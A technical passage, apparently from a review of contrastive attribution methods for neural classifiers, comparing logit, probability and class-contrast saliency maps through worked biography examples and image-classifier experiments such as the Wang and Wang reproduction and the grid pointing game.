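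The foil's loss works better when the predicted class has nearly all the probability, because its gradient is then close to ∇z_t − ∇z_f. Prabhushankar and colleagues used this loss to compute maps for all 999 foils for a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a bull mastiff. Most of the maps were alike, and the dog's face was the likely reason for the classification whether the foil was a golf ball or a minibus. The maps share the term ∇z_t, which would explain part of the resemblance. When the researchers used "bull mastiff" as its own foil, the map highlighted a cat elsewhere in the picture, as expected from the loss −log p_t, which rises with evidence against the target.

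Even the exact pairwise contrast shows only how far a word separates two classes, not whether it supports one or counts against the other. "Ward" has a contrast of 2 because it supports nurse. "Engine" has the same contrast, but it contributes −1 to nurse and −3 to its rivals, so it supports none of them.

### Dominant pairs and improbable foils

The biography with "hospital" had logits of 6, 5 and 1, which gave nurse a probability of 0.727, surgeon 0.268 and dentist 0.005. When two classes dominate like this, the attribution map for one class's probability is nearly the negative of the other's, and neither map shows much about the third class.

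| Word | Gradient of nurse probability | Gradient of surgeon probability | Nurse logit minus surgeon logit | Nurse logit minus dentist logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "hospital" | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0 | 4 |
| "ward" | 0.198 | −0.195 | 1 | 1 |

The maps nearly mirror each other because the attributions must sum to zero across the classes. The nurse map is still a good guide to the choice between nurse and surgeon, since surgeon has 98 per cent of the weight among the rival classes.

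The nurse map is a poor guide to the choice between nurse and dentist. "Hospital" accounts for four of the five points in nurse's lead over dentist, but its gradient in the map is only 0.014. Someone using the map to find out why the model scored dentist lower than nurse would conclude that "ward" was almost the whole reason.

Explaining the improbable class instead comes closer to a contrast with the winning class. In the log-odds of dentist, "hospital" gets −4 and "ward" gets −0.73, compared with −4 and −1 for the dentist logit minus the nurse logit. The approximation improves as the winner's probability rises. VGG-16 classified the altered photograph as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999, so a map of the probability of "boxer" would be almost exactly a contrast between "boxer" and "airliner", apart from scale.

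### The average rival and the strongest rival

Users do not always have a foil in mind, and some methods choose one automatically. Mean contrast subtracts the plain average of the rivals' logits:

z_t − (1 / (C − 1)) Σ_{s≠t} z_s

Strongest-rival contrast, which Wang and Wang call max contrast, subtracts the highest rival logit:

z_t − max_{s≠t} z_s

Neither changes when every logit shifts by the same amount, so both give "clinic" an attribution of zero. Their attributions for "hospital" differ in the biography with logits of 6, 5 and 1.

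| Construction | "clinic" | "hospital" | "ward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contrast | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strongest-rival contrast | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |

Mean contrast suits the question of what sets nurse apart from occupations in general. It ranks "hospital" first because the word separates nurse from dentist, and it gives dentist as much weight as surgeon even though dentist's probability is only 0.005. In Wang and Wang's classifier of 200 bird species, even a close competitor gets only 1/199 of the weight.

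Strongest-rival contrast explains the decision margin, which is positive exactly when the target wins. For a losing class, the strongest rival is the winner, so the same formula explains why the class lost. However, the foil can change abruptly. In the first biography, surgeon and dentist tie at 5. If surgeon's logit were 5.01, "operation" would get −1 and "teeth" 0. If dentist's were 5.01 instead, the two words would get +1 and −2, even though the probabilities would hardly differ between the two cases.

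Comparing a class only with its strongest rival also ignores every class below the top two. Wang and Wang show a bird to which the network assigned probabilities of 0.484 for "groove billed ani", 0.251 for "fish crow" and 0.182 for "shiny cowbird". The ani and the crow were each other's strongest rivals, so their strongest-rival maps were exact opposites. In the weighted maps, the bird's head supported the cowbird more than the ani. Readers need the cowbird's map as well as the ani's to see this, because the ani's map averages over the crow and the cowbird.

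### Contrastive versions of relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a contrast between classes more than most methods do. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* reports nearly identical LRP maps for an image's three most probable classes, and even for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The paper traces this to the ReLU and pooling layers, where the image determines which units are active. Relevance can flow back only through those units, so it reaches roughly the same pixels whichever class is being explained.

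The contrastive version of LRP subtracts a map of "non-zebra" from the map of "zebra". It starts the target's relevance at z_t and each rival's at −z_t / (C − 1), and finally sets negative values to zero. On photographs containing both zebras and elephants, its maps separated the two animals, while ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for either class.

The paper also offers a second version that represents the opposite concept by reversing the signs of the target's own last-layer weights. This contrasts evidence for the target with evidence against it. The paper treats the two versions as much the same because they located objects about equally well in VGG-16, but only the first compares the target with other classes.

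Iwana and colleagues object to the equal penalties. In their small example network, one hidden unit clearly supports the target, but the penalties from two rival classes cancel all its relevance, and the map highlights the wrong input. Their softmax-gradient LRP starts from p_t (1 − p_t) for the target and −p_t p_s for each rival, so the probable rivals receive most of the penalty. In a photograph labelled "spider web", it removed the spider from the map almost entirely. That is reasonable if the question is why the network predicted the web rather than the spider, but someone asking what suggests a web might expect the map to include the spider.

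They also report that the maps were poor when the object filled the whole picture and when the target was a minor part of it, as with "chocolate sauce", where the subtraction for other classes overwhelmed the target.

The propagation rule is also a problem. In both papers, the rule for hidden layers divides a class's relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions to that class, so a unit receives a share of each logit rather than its number of points. For the biography with logits of 6, 5 and 1, the rule gives these scores before the negative values are deleted. The last column is scaled so that "ward" gets 1.

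| Word | Weighted contrast | Contrastive LRP | Softmax-gradient LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 0 | −2.6 | −0.29 |
| "hospital" | 0.07 | 1.6 | −0.71 |
| "ward" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Hospital" adds 4 to both the nurse and surgeon logits, which is two thirds of the nurse logit and four fifths of the surgeon logit. When nurse is the target, softmax-gradient LRP therefore subtracts more for surgeon than it adds for nurse, and "hospital" gets a negative value. "Clinic" also gets a negative value, although it has no effect on any probability. Deleting the negative values hides both errors and leaves only "ward". When surgeon is the target, the signs reverse, so "clinic" and "hospital" are still shown as support for surgeon.

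Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, describe contrastive LRP with another foil. In their formula, the rival classes start from their own logits, and a normalisation step matches their total to the target's. For their own method, they replace the logits with scores that fall as a class's logit gets further from the target's, and then apply the softmax. This stops the winning class from dominating the map of a less probable one. It also changes the comparison, because the main rivals are now the classes with logits close to the target's, even if none of them was close to winning.

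### Projection onto the difference of class weights

Jacovi and colleagues apply the contrast to the hidden representation instead of the output. Let h be the list of activations that enters the last layer, and let u = w_t − w_f be the difference between the weight vectors of the fact and the foil. Ignoring bias terms, the pairwise contrast is z_t − z_f = u · h. Their method keeps only the part of h that lies along u:

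C(h) = ((u · h) / (u · u)) u

Everything at right angles to u contributes equally to both logits, so removing it leaves their difference unchanged. To test a word, they mask it, run the model again and measure the change in

p_t / (p_t + p_f)

This quantity equals the sigmoid of z_t − z_f, so unlike the difference of probabilities, it does not depend on the logits of other classes. It depends on h only through u · h, which the projection preserves, so the projection does not change it. Words can therefore be ranked by the change in this quantity without using the projection. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that the projection preserves the measure by construction, and they use a different measure when they test the projection alone.

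They used this measure to examine a RoBERTa language model that assigns biographies to 27 occupations. They masked names and pronouns to test whether the model relied on demographic clues. When the model had predicted "nurse", these words favoured nurse over physician by 3.5 percentage points and over surgeon by 1.8, but over composer by only 0.1. When it had predicted "physician", names and pronouns favoured physician over professor by 0.6 points, but nurse over physician by 0.3. This is the same pattern as in the "operation" example, here in a trained model, although the effects are small. A softmax attribution would have averaged them.

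Jacovi and colleagues' other test feeds the projection C(h) to the last layer in place of h and measures how much the probabilities of all 27 occupations change. It uses a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For predictions of "nurse", the change was 2.3 when the foil was physician and 0.7 when it was software engineer. They infer that the contrast with physician plays little part in most nurse predictions. But the change could be large even if that contrast were important in close cases, because the direction that separates nurse from physician may preserve little of what separates nurse from accountant.

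The method allows only one foil at a time, and the researchers leave extending it to several foils for future work. It also applies only to information still present in the last hidden layer.

### Groups of confusable classes

A picture of several objects calls for more than one kind of comparison. Xie, Li and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, give the example of a photograph for which ResNet-50 gave cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. "Cello" and "violin" are competing names for one object, while the other three are competing names for a second object. The softmax weights don't reflect this difference, and they give acoustic guitar almost four times as much influence as violin on the explanation of "cello".

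Xie and colleagues find such groups from the classifier's own behaviour. They run it on the training images, list the most probable classes for each image, and cluster classes that often appear together in these lists. For a new image, they take up to five top classes and sort them into the groups. A group C has the logit

z_C = log Σ_{c∈C} exp(z_c)

One heatmap contrasts each group with the other groups, and a second contrasts each class with the rest of its own group. The softmax denominator cancels for groups as it does for single classes, so for groups C and D, z_C − z_D is exactly the log of the ratio of their total probabilities. In the example, the first heatmap separated the two instruments, and the second highlighted the bottom of the body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin".

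The exact relation does not hold for every heatmap built this way. Xie and colleagues allow the underlying maps to come from logits or probabilities, but subtracting probability maps lets classes outside the comparison affect the result again. The subtraction can also miss features such as "engine" if negative values have already been removed from the maps, as in standard Grad-CAM.

The grouping also has limits. "Computer mouse" and "computer keyboard" are grouped because they often appear in the same picture, although they are not competing labels for the same object. A foil outside the top five also gets no map.

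In a user study, 120 students tried to match two heatmaps to two confusable labels. Among the 60 postgraduates, those who saw separate maps for each class were right 45 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while those who saw the two-stage maps were right 83 per cent. The figures for the 60 first-year undergraduates were 40 and 75 per cent. Contrasting the classes clearly makes the maps easier to tell apart. But a participant can match a highlighted red cross to "ambulance" from general knowledge, so a correct match does not confirm that the network relied on the cross.

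Xie and colleagues also review how earlier methods chose the foil, and their list shows how easily a foil can be misreported. They place Jacovi and colleagues among those who contrast a class with all others, but the first pair of terms in that method is a single fact and a single foil. They also list Wang and Wang among those who use the runner-up, although Wang and Wang argue against relying on it.

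### Whether the network compares classes before its output

Jacovi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from contrastive attributions, writing that their method allows model behaviour to "consider only contrastive reasoning". The argument is that a model prefers t to f exactly when u · h is positive, so C(h) keeps everything the last layer uses to rank the two classes. Both claims are correct for a linear last layer. A word that changes u · h can also fairly be said to help the model separate the classes.

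The last layer computes w_t · h and w_f · h separately, and neither calculation uses the other class's weights, as Jacovi and colleagues point out. The researcher forms u by subtracting one weight vector from the other. The contrast in the explained quantity therefore comes from the researcher's question and would be there whatever the hidden layers did, so it doesn't show that the network reasons by comparing the two classes.

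Two small invented networks illustrate the gap. Both classify inputs as nurse or surgeon, and both first compute two numbers, n for evidence of nursing and s for evidence of surgery. The "separate" network uses n and s directly as its logits. The "comparing" network computes d = n − s in a further hidden layer and outputs logits of d/2 and −d/2. If n is 3 and s is 2, the logits are 3 and 2 in the separate network and 0.5 and −0.5 in the comparing network, but both networks give nurse a probability of 0.731.

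The difference between the logits is n − s in both networks for every input. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and word deletion therefore produce the same pairwise attributions for both networks, although only one network compares the occupations before its output. An experiment that changes only the input and records only the probabilities cannot distinguish the two networks.

This limits what input interventions can establish. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) trained a generative network to turn an image of one class into a similar image of a chosen foil. They attributed the classifier's output to the differences between the two images, then copied the highlighted pixels from the original into the altered version. If a small patch restores the original classification, it contains features that this classifier uses to separate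 the two classes. This is good evidence about which pixels matter for distinguishing the class from its foil, but the separate and comparing networks would both pass the test with the same patch.

Testing whether classes interact inside the network requires examining its hidden layers. A researcher could look for a pattern of activations that carries the evidence for surgeon and replace it with the pattern from a biography that has no such evidence. If the later activations that carry the evidence for nurse then rise, the two classes interact. If holding those nurse activations at their original values reduces the intervention's effect on the decision, the interaction helps to determine the answer. As a control, the researcher could replace unrelated patterns of the same size, because any disturbance may spread through later layers.

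A drop in the nurse logit would not be enough to show that the model compared nurse with dentist before the last step. Softmax training can give the nurse logit negative weights on words such as "teeth", so evidence for dentist can lower it at the last step.

Jacovi and colleagues intervened on a hidden representation by removing the directions that linearly encode gender from the last hidden layer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest contrastive effect was 0.804, for paralegal against attorney. For nurse against physician it was 0.084. This shows that the model used gender in its last layer to separate some occupations, but it does not test whether evidence for one occupation suppresses evidence for another. They also caution that removing a concept from the last layer can miss its use in earlier ones. For negation in a sentence-comparison task, the removal was inconclusive, and they rewrote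 the sentences by hand instead.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* reports a test on eight hidden units in VGG-16. In a photograph of a toyshop, the researchers masked the patch most relevant to each unit in turn and recorded the activations of all eight. The unit whose patch was masked often had the largest fall in activation. This suggests that several units detect different toys, but the units do not represent rival classes, and the researchers changed the image rather than the activations directly.

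A defender of contrastive attributions can reply that none of this matters, because a classifier's decision is the comparison of its scores. The network outputs "nurse" because the nurse logit is the highest, so a feature that raises it relative to the surgeon logit is a reason for nurse rather than surgeon. Contrastive explanations of people's decisions work the same way. If two examiners mark two candidates separately and the higher mark wins the prize, the difference in marks explains why one candidate won rather than the other, even though neither examiner compared them.

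The reply is right about the decision and is enough to answer a question about fact and foil. But it does not support claims about reasoning in the hidden layers, and those claims have practical consequences. An engineer can erase the evidence for surgeon in the separate network without changing the nurse logit, but erasing d in the comparing network removes the evidence for both occupations.

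## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers have tested contrastive maps on image classifiers in two main ways. Some alter the pixels a map highlights and record how the network's output changes. Others check whether the map highlights the relevant object in images where they know its location. Contrastive maps usually do better than logit maps when the score is a probability, but part of that advantage comes from the choice of score.

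### Tiny changes along the gradient

Wang and Wang first tested changes too small for a person to see. They used nine convolutional networks and all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, and computed four maps for each image: the gradient of the target's logit and its mean, strongest-rival and weighted contrasts. They then raised pixel values where the map was positive and lowered them where it was negative, in one, two or ten steps, changing no pixel by more than ε in total.

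Wang and Wang reported ε as 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025, they learned from Wang and Wang that the true value was 0.003. Even 0.003 is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

Following the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the networks' accuracy more than following any other map. Following the logit gradient raised the logit without a matching gain in probability or accuracy. Wang and Wang take this as support for contrastive explanations.

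However, calculus predicts much of this result before anyone runs a network. If each pixel i changes by a small amount δ_i, the probability changes by approximately

Δp_t ≈ Σ_i δ_i ∂p_t/∂x_i ≤ ε Σ_i |∂p_t/∂x_i|

The sum is largest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the probability. The signs of the weighted contrast give these directions, because the weighted contrast equals the gradient of the probability divided by a positive number. To a first approximation, then, no other map can raise the probability more in a single step. By the same argument, the logit gradient is the best map for raising the logit. The experiment confirms that the networks respond almost linearly to such small changes, but it can't show whether it is better to explain the probability or the logit.

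### Keeping only part of the picture

Wang and Wang's second experiment made much larger changes, so its outcome was harder to predict. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on five collections of similar-looking classes: 200 bird species (the CUB-200 dataset), 100 aircraft, 101 dishes, 102 flowers and 196 cars. For the two most probable classes of each image, they computed Grad-CAM maps without the final ReLU, which kept the negative values. They then kept the pixels with positive values and blurred the rest, and separately did the same for the pixels with negative values.

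Their score was the relative probability of the two classes, p_1 / (p_1 + p_2) for the leading class and p_2 / (p_1 + p_2) for the runner-up. They averaged it over the images where the runner-up's probability was above 0.1. If a map is accurate for the runner-up, keeping its positive pixels should raise the runner-up's score, and keeping its negative pixels should lower it.

| Images | Runner-up before blurring | Positive pixels kept, logit map | Positive pixels kept, weighted contrast | Negative pixels kept, logit map | Negative pixels kept, weighted contrast |
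|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Dishes | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

The logit maps for birds hardly separated evidence for the runner-up from evidence against it. Keeping the positive pixels raised the runner-up's score to 0.406, and keeping the negative ones raised it to 0.418. Both rises may come largely from the blurring, since the score would move towards 0.5 if the image had too little detail left to tell the two species apart. With the weighted contrast, the two results were far apart, and the score rose above its starting value with the positive pixels and fell below it with the negative ones.

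Wang and Wang repeated the test with black or average-coloured pixels instead of blurring, and with a second method that multiplies each activation by its own gradient. The weighted contrast did better in all 120 comparisons.

No theorem guaranteed this result, because blurring half a picture is a large change and a Grad-CAM map is coarse. But the score suits the weighted contrast, because the relative probability depends only on the difference between the two leading logits. When two classes dominate, the weighted contrast is close to the attribution of that difference.

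### The 2025 reproduction

Eriksson and colleagues wrote their own code and tested three claims from the original paper. The first was that following the weighted contrast changes probability and accuracy together, while changes in the logit do not match them. They confirmed this, though their numbers differed somewhat, which they attributed to newer network weights. The strongest-rival contrast also raised probability and accuracy, while the mean contrast behaved like the plain logit gradient. They also corrected the printed formula for the pixel changes, because it would have let pixel values leave the valid range.

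The second claim was that the weighted contrast highlights the areas that matter most when several classes are close. To check this, they repeated the blurring test on birds, this time blurring equal numbers of pixels for both maps. Otherwise, a map with a larger positive area would keep more of the picture, which could help it regardless of which pixels it highlights.

| Runner-up among birds, positive pixels kept, rest blurred | Logit map | Weighted contrast | Gap |
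|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.370 |
| Grad-CAM, reproduction | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.298 |
| Activation times gradient, original | 0.450 | 0.749 | 0.299 |
| Activation times gradient, reproduction | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.178 |

The weighted contrast still performed clearly better, but the gaps were smaller. This suggests that unequal areas had contributed to the original result, although the reproduction also used a newly trained network. The heatmaps matched less well, with much larger negative areas in Eriksson and colleagues' reproduction than in the published pictures. In all the images they selected, the ordinary Grad-CAM map had a larger negative area than positive area, the opposite of what Wang and Wang had reported.

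The third claim is that the approach transfers easily to other methods that work backwards through the network. Eriksson and colleagues consider this supported, which seems generous. The approach worked for XGradCAM, but they had to alter FullGrad heavily, and Grad-CAM on a vision transformer gave mostly "nonsense results" that seemed unrelated to the picture. The few good examples came from layers chosen because they happened to work for those images.

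Eriksson and colleagues also looked at the images that Wang and Wang had left out, in which the runner-up's probability was below 0.1. The leading class had an average relative probability of 0.985 in these images. Keeping its positive pixels and blurring the rest gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. The score started too near its maximum to show much difference, but the heatmaps also looked the same when the runner-up's probability was close to zero. They suggest that when no rival stands out, the rivals' maps largely cancel in the weighted average, so subtracting it changes little. The negative pixels still gave the weighted contrast a modest advantage, lowering the score to 0.351, compared with 0.442 for the logit map. The large differences in the main experiment therefore apply to images the network was unsure about.

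### A probability map scored by probability

In their reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues object mainly that every result in the original paper uses the class probability to judge the maps. They find it "obvious" that a map computed from the probability will do better on such a measure than one computed from the logit. For the tiny pixel changes, the inequality above proves this, at least to a first approximation. For the blurring tests, the objection is strong but not proven. They think the heatmaps may be the original paper's greatest contribution, because these show which areas matter for a particular class.

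The objection does not apply when the question is why the network preferred one bird to another. The answer depends on the pixels that change the probabilities, and the blurring test shows that the weighted contrast identifies them better. But the tests cannot show whether logit maps are generally less faithful, because they do not measure how well a map accounts for the logit.

One way to avoid the circularity is to score maps by where they place their attributions, without looking at the output at all.

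### The grid pointing game

In the grid pointing game, researchers join several photographs of different classes, usually four, into one image and compute an attribution map for each class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. With four photographs, a map with evenly spread attribution scores 0.25.

The game's score doesn't use probabilities, but it still favors contrastive maps, because every picture is designed to include classes that compete with the target, and a contrastive map subtracts the evidence for them. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes the same effect in maps that average a network's output over many randomly masked versions of a picture. In an image with a dog and a cat, the cell with the cat received a low score for "dog" because whenever the mask left the cat visible, the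 probability of "cat" rose and that of "dog" had to fall. A cell containing neither animal didn't lower the probability of "dog" in this way, and its score for "dog" was too high because it was often visible together with the dog.

Wang and Wang, however, conclude that logit maps localise objects better, while contrastive maps are better at showing differences between classes. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of image. If a photograph contains one bird and the score counts attribution anywhere on the bird, a logit map benefits from covering features that all birds share, while a contrastive map may cover only the beak. In a grid of a zebra and three other animals, features that the animals share also appear in the wrong quarters, so a logit map loses points for highlighting them there.

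A high score does not prove that a map is faithful, because the grid only establishes where the object is, and the network may use other parts of the image. The grass around a bison might raise the logit for "zebra", even though the zebra is in the neighbouring quarter. A faithful map for "zebra" would then highlight that grass and score lower.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) removes this uncertainty by changing the network. Its DiFull test gives each quarter a separate classification head that the other quarters cannot influence, so any attribution outside the correct quarter must be wrong. Grad-CAM still highlights regions there. This can happen because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid.

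A map can also score well without depending on the network. *READ* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for video models, scored maps by whether they highlighted the hands and objects in short clips. One control highlighted the centre of the frame regardless of the clip, model or class. It still achieved substantial localisation scores, presumably because people tend to film the action in the middle.

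*Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) examined networks that had to tell cats from a second class and found that they relied mainly on the features of one class. With only two classes, a network can do this by treating the absence of those features as evidence for the other class. Attribution maps for the other class still highlighted mostly the right object, so they would have passed a localisation test. However, altering the highlighted pixels did not change the output as the maps implied.

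### Competition between finished maps

The grid pointing game is one of the main tests in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Walter, Vreeken and Fischer, 2025). The paper names the use of logits as a main cause of maps that highlight irrelevant features along with relevant ones. According to the summary published with it at ICML, existing pipelines often don't account for how a network decides for one class over another. The latest version, from February 2026, compares attributions across several classes and reports improvements of up to a factor of two for 18 attribution methods on 7 network architectures.

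The first version, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), covered 5 methods on 6 architectures. It described the same general problem but did not single out logits as its cause. It called the procedure VAR, for "visualizing actually relevant features", and set it out in three steps. First, one computes an ordinary map for each class in a chosen set, usually from the logits. Let A_c(i) be the attribution of pixel i for class c. The second step applies a softmax to the attributions at each pixel:

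M_c(i) = exp(A_c(i) / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(A_k(i) / 0.1)

With K classes, an even split would give each class a share of 1/K. The third step keeps only the pixels where the target's share exceeds 1/K by at least a small margin, and multiplies their attributions by that share.

This resembles explaining a softmax probability, but the softmax here compares attributions instead of logits and doesn't use the classes' probabilities. The table shows the difference for the biography classifier, with words in place of pixels. It uses the biography in which "hospital" supports both nurse and surgeon, and adds the word "engine", which counts against all three occupations. The last column applies the three steps to the unscaled contributions.

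| Word | Nurse logit | Surgeon logit | Dentist logit | Weighted contrast for nurse | VAR score for nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "hospital" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 2 |
| "ward" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "engine" | −1 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

Both methods remove "clinic", and the weighted contrast nearly removes "hospital" too. VAR keeps "hospital" because it ignores how probable the competing classes are. Nurse's share of "hospital" is half, which is more than a third, so VAR keeps the word at half its original value and ranks it first. Walter and colleagues consider this an advantage because their method can recover features that related classes share.

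VAR's output is still a logit attribution. Competition between classes determines which features stay on the map, but the size and sign of their scores come from a single logit. For example, the word "engine" raises the probability of nurse, but VAR leaves its score negative. Adding 5 to all three contributions of "ward" would raise its VAR score from 1 to about 6 without changing any probability.

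Improvements from VAR therefore support only the more general point that a map for one class gives little information until it is compared with the maps for other classes. They do not show that the softmax probability is the better quantity to explain. Walter and colleagues rejected the softmax output as a target because its flatness causes numerical problems, which the log-odds would have avoided. In the first version, they compared VAR only with the original maps, so those results do not show whether it improves on a map of the log-odds.

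The choice of competing classes also matters. The first version's grid tests compared the four classes in the grid, so the procedure already had the list of possible answers. With ResNet-50, the share of attribution in the correct quarter rose by an average of 0.24. On ordinary photographs with several objects, the average rise was 0.04. For users without a natural set of alternatives, Walter and colleagues suggest comparing the most probable classes with the least probable one, or only the most and least probable.

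Walter and colleagues also ran a test that starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, while recording the network's accuracy and its probability for the class. With ResNet-50, VAR improved the scores of all five methods by 0.01 or 0.02. With a vision transformer, it lowered three scores and left two unchanged. Contrastive maps therefore do not always score better on probability-based tests, since the pixels VAR keeps need not be those that raise the probability fastest. In the researchers' example of a coffee mug, the map emphasises the handle because it distinguishes a mug from a beer glass. Restoring the handle alone may help the network less than restoring the whole mug.

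Another demonstration comes closer to testing competition. In a picture of a zebra and a bison, the network gave zebra a probability of 1.00. Removing the pixels that ordinary Guided Backpropagation highlighted for "bison" reduced this to 0.00, so the map had covered evidence for the zebra too. After VAR, removing the pixels highlighted for "bison" left zebra at 0.97, while removing those for "zebra" reduced it to 0.01. The paper shows only three pictures of this kind.

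### Labels competing for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, had already proposed a stricter competition. They trained a network on handwritten digits and computed input times gradient for every label. The shape of a 3 was clearly visible in every map, including those for 5 and 7. A map that looks the same for every label probably reflects the edges in the picture more than the reasons for the prediction.

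Their remedy compares each pixel's attribution scores for the different labels' logits. It keeps a positive score for the chosen label only if no other label has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other label has a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero. They argue that scores for different labels are comparable because, in a ReLU network without biases, each label's scores add up exactly to its logit. In VGG-19, which has biases, they found a roughly linear relation between the sum and the logit instead.

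Under this rule, a tiny difference can determine whether a pixel appears in a class's map. If a pixel adds 4.01 to the logit for "zebra" and 4.00 to the logit for "bison", the zebra map shows the full 4.01. If the numbers are reversed, the zebra map shows nothing at that pixel. Attributing the difference between the two logits would instead give the pixel 0.01 in the first case and −0.01 in the second. VAR reduces this effect by letting several classes keep part of a pixel's score.

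Gupta and Arora wanted their maps to pass the "sanity checks" that Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. One check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network has learned. Input times gradient does badly because the picture remains recognisable even when multiplied by random gradients. With competition, VGG-19's map became almost blank when the researchers randomised any one layer.

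They explain why the maps are blank. In a network with random weights and k labels, each label is equally likely to give the highest score, so a pixel has only a 1/k chance of staying on the chosen label's map, or one in a thousand for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The competition would therefore produce a nearly blank map for a random network even if its map for a trained network were wrong. Passing the check shows that the map depends on the trained weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from enough.

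Gupta and Arora give two reasons why the trained network's map does not go blank. The better one is that the chosen label's logit is often two to four times as high as the others, which gives it an advantage when the rule compares them. The other is that if each label concentrates its score on a fifth of the pixels, two labels should compete for only 4 per cent of them. This is less convincing because the rule compares the chosen label with all the others, and if 999 rivals each covered a random fifth of the picture, nearly every pixel would be covered by at least one of them.

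### Overlap between the maps of two classes

*CASE* (2025) measures how similar the attribution maps for different classes are. It computes maps of the same image for two labels and counts how many of the highest-scoring features appear in both. Across four architectures and two datasets, most of the five widely used methods tested failed to distinguish competing classes, even when the classes were barely related.

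High overlap makes the two classes harder to compare, but it does not prove that either map is wrong. In the biography, "hospital" contributes most to both the nurse logit and the surgeon logit, so two accurate logit maps should both show this. Heavy overlap is more suspicious for unrelated classes, such as a zebra and a teapot.

The paper then introduces a method, also called CASE, that subtracts the parts of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network often confuses it with. The method outperformed the older ones on the overlap test and matched them on faithfulness. Its design partly guarantees the overlap result, since it removes exactly what the test penalises. Eriksson and colleagues identified the same kind of circularity, with probability in place of overlap. The faithfulness result is more informative, because it suggests that making the maps more distinct did not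 make them better at identifying what the network relied on, at least on the measures used.

*READ* measures class sensitivity by the correlation between the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up, where lower is better. When two classes dominate, their signed probability maps are nearly negatives of each other, so the correlation could approach −1, the best possible score, because of the softmax alone.

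### Planted evidence

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding in advance what the network will rely on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) randomly reassigned the labels of a set of photographs, so that the original contents no longer predicted the label. It then added a manipulation, such as a watermark, to the images of one class only. If a network reaches more than 95 per cent accuracy on such data, nearly all of that accuracy must come from the manipulation. A faithful map should therefore place almost all its attribution on the manipulation, even if it is a faint watermark.

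The score depends on where the researchers placed the watermark, and the network's accuracy confirms that it uses the watermark. This addresses the weakness of the grid pointing game. But the experiment has only two classes, one watermarked and one not, so it reveals little about competition among several rivals.

A 2024 benchmark compared attribution maps of logits and probabilities in image classifiers with different numbers of classes. The classifiers had backdoors, hidden rules that make a network assign any image containing a small trigger to a particular class. For some attribution methods, logit maps located the trigger better than probability maps, but the gap shrank as the number of classes grew. This is evidence against treating logits as generally inferior.

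The result makes sense for this task because a trigger raises its class above every rival, so a logit map can reveal it without a contrast between classes. The trigger also tends to make the network almost certain of its answer, and the resulting saturation can distort some probability maps. Networks with more classes are often less certain, which might explain why the gap shrank. However, finding a trigger is much easier than finding the difference between two similar birds.

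*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) tests such differences directly. It pairs bird species that differ only in certain parts, such as the head and wings, and subtracts one species' map from the other's to answer "why A and not B?" In its leading example, the difference between two CAM maps missed both parts, while the paper's own method, CALM, highlighted them. The score does not use probabilities, and it compares a class with a specific alternative. But it takes the correct answer from the birds' anatomy. A network might tell the two species apart by the branches they sit on, and a faithful map would then score poorly.

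Planting two pieces of evidence would combine the strengths of these designs. Suppose researchers train a network on three classes of images in which only two marks are informative. Class A has a mark in both the left and right corners, B has only the left mark, and C has only the right. The right mark then separates A from B, and the left mark separates A from C. A map that explains the prediction of A rather than B should highlight only the right mark, while a map of A's logit may highlight both. The researchers could delete each mark to confirm that the network uses it this way, and then score every map by location alone.

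## Text classifiers and human explanations

Researchers can ask people which words in a text justify a label and compare their choices with an attribution. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) did this for both ordinary and contrastive explanations in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*. They were testing a claim, which goes back to Lipton and Miller, that contrastive explanations are closer to how people explain things.

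### One logit compared with a difference of two

Eberle and colleagues computed ordinary attributions for z_t, the logit of the model's top label, and contrastive attributions for the pairwise contrast z_t − z_f. They computed both with LRP, input times gradient, and the gradient norm. The gradient norm measures the overall size of the gradient at each word and has no sign.

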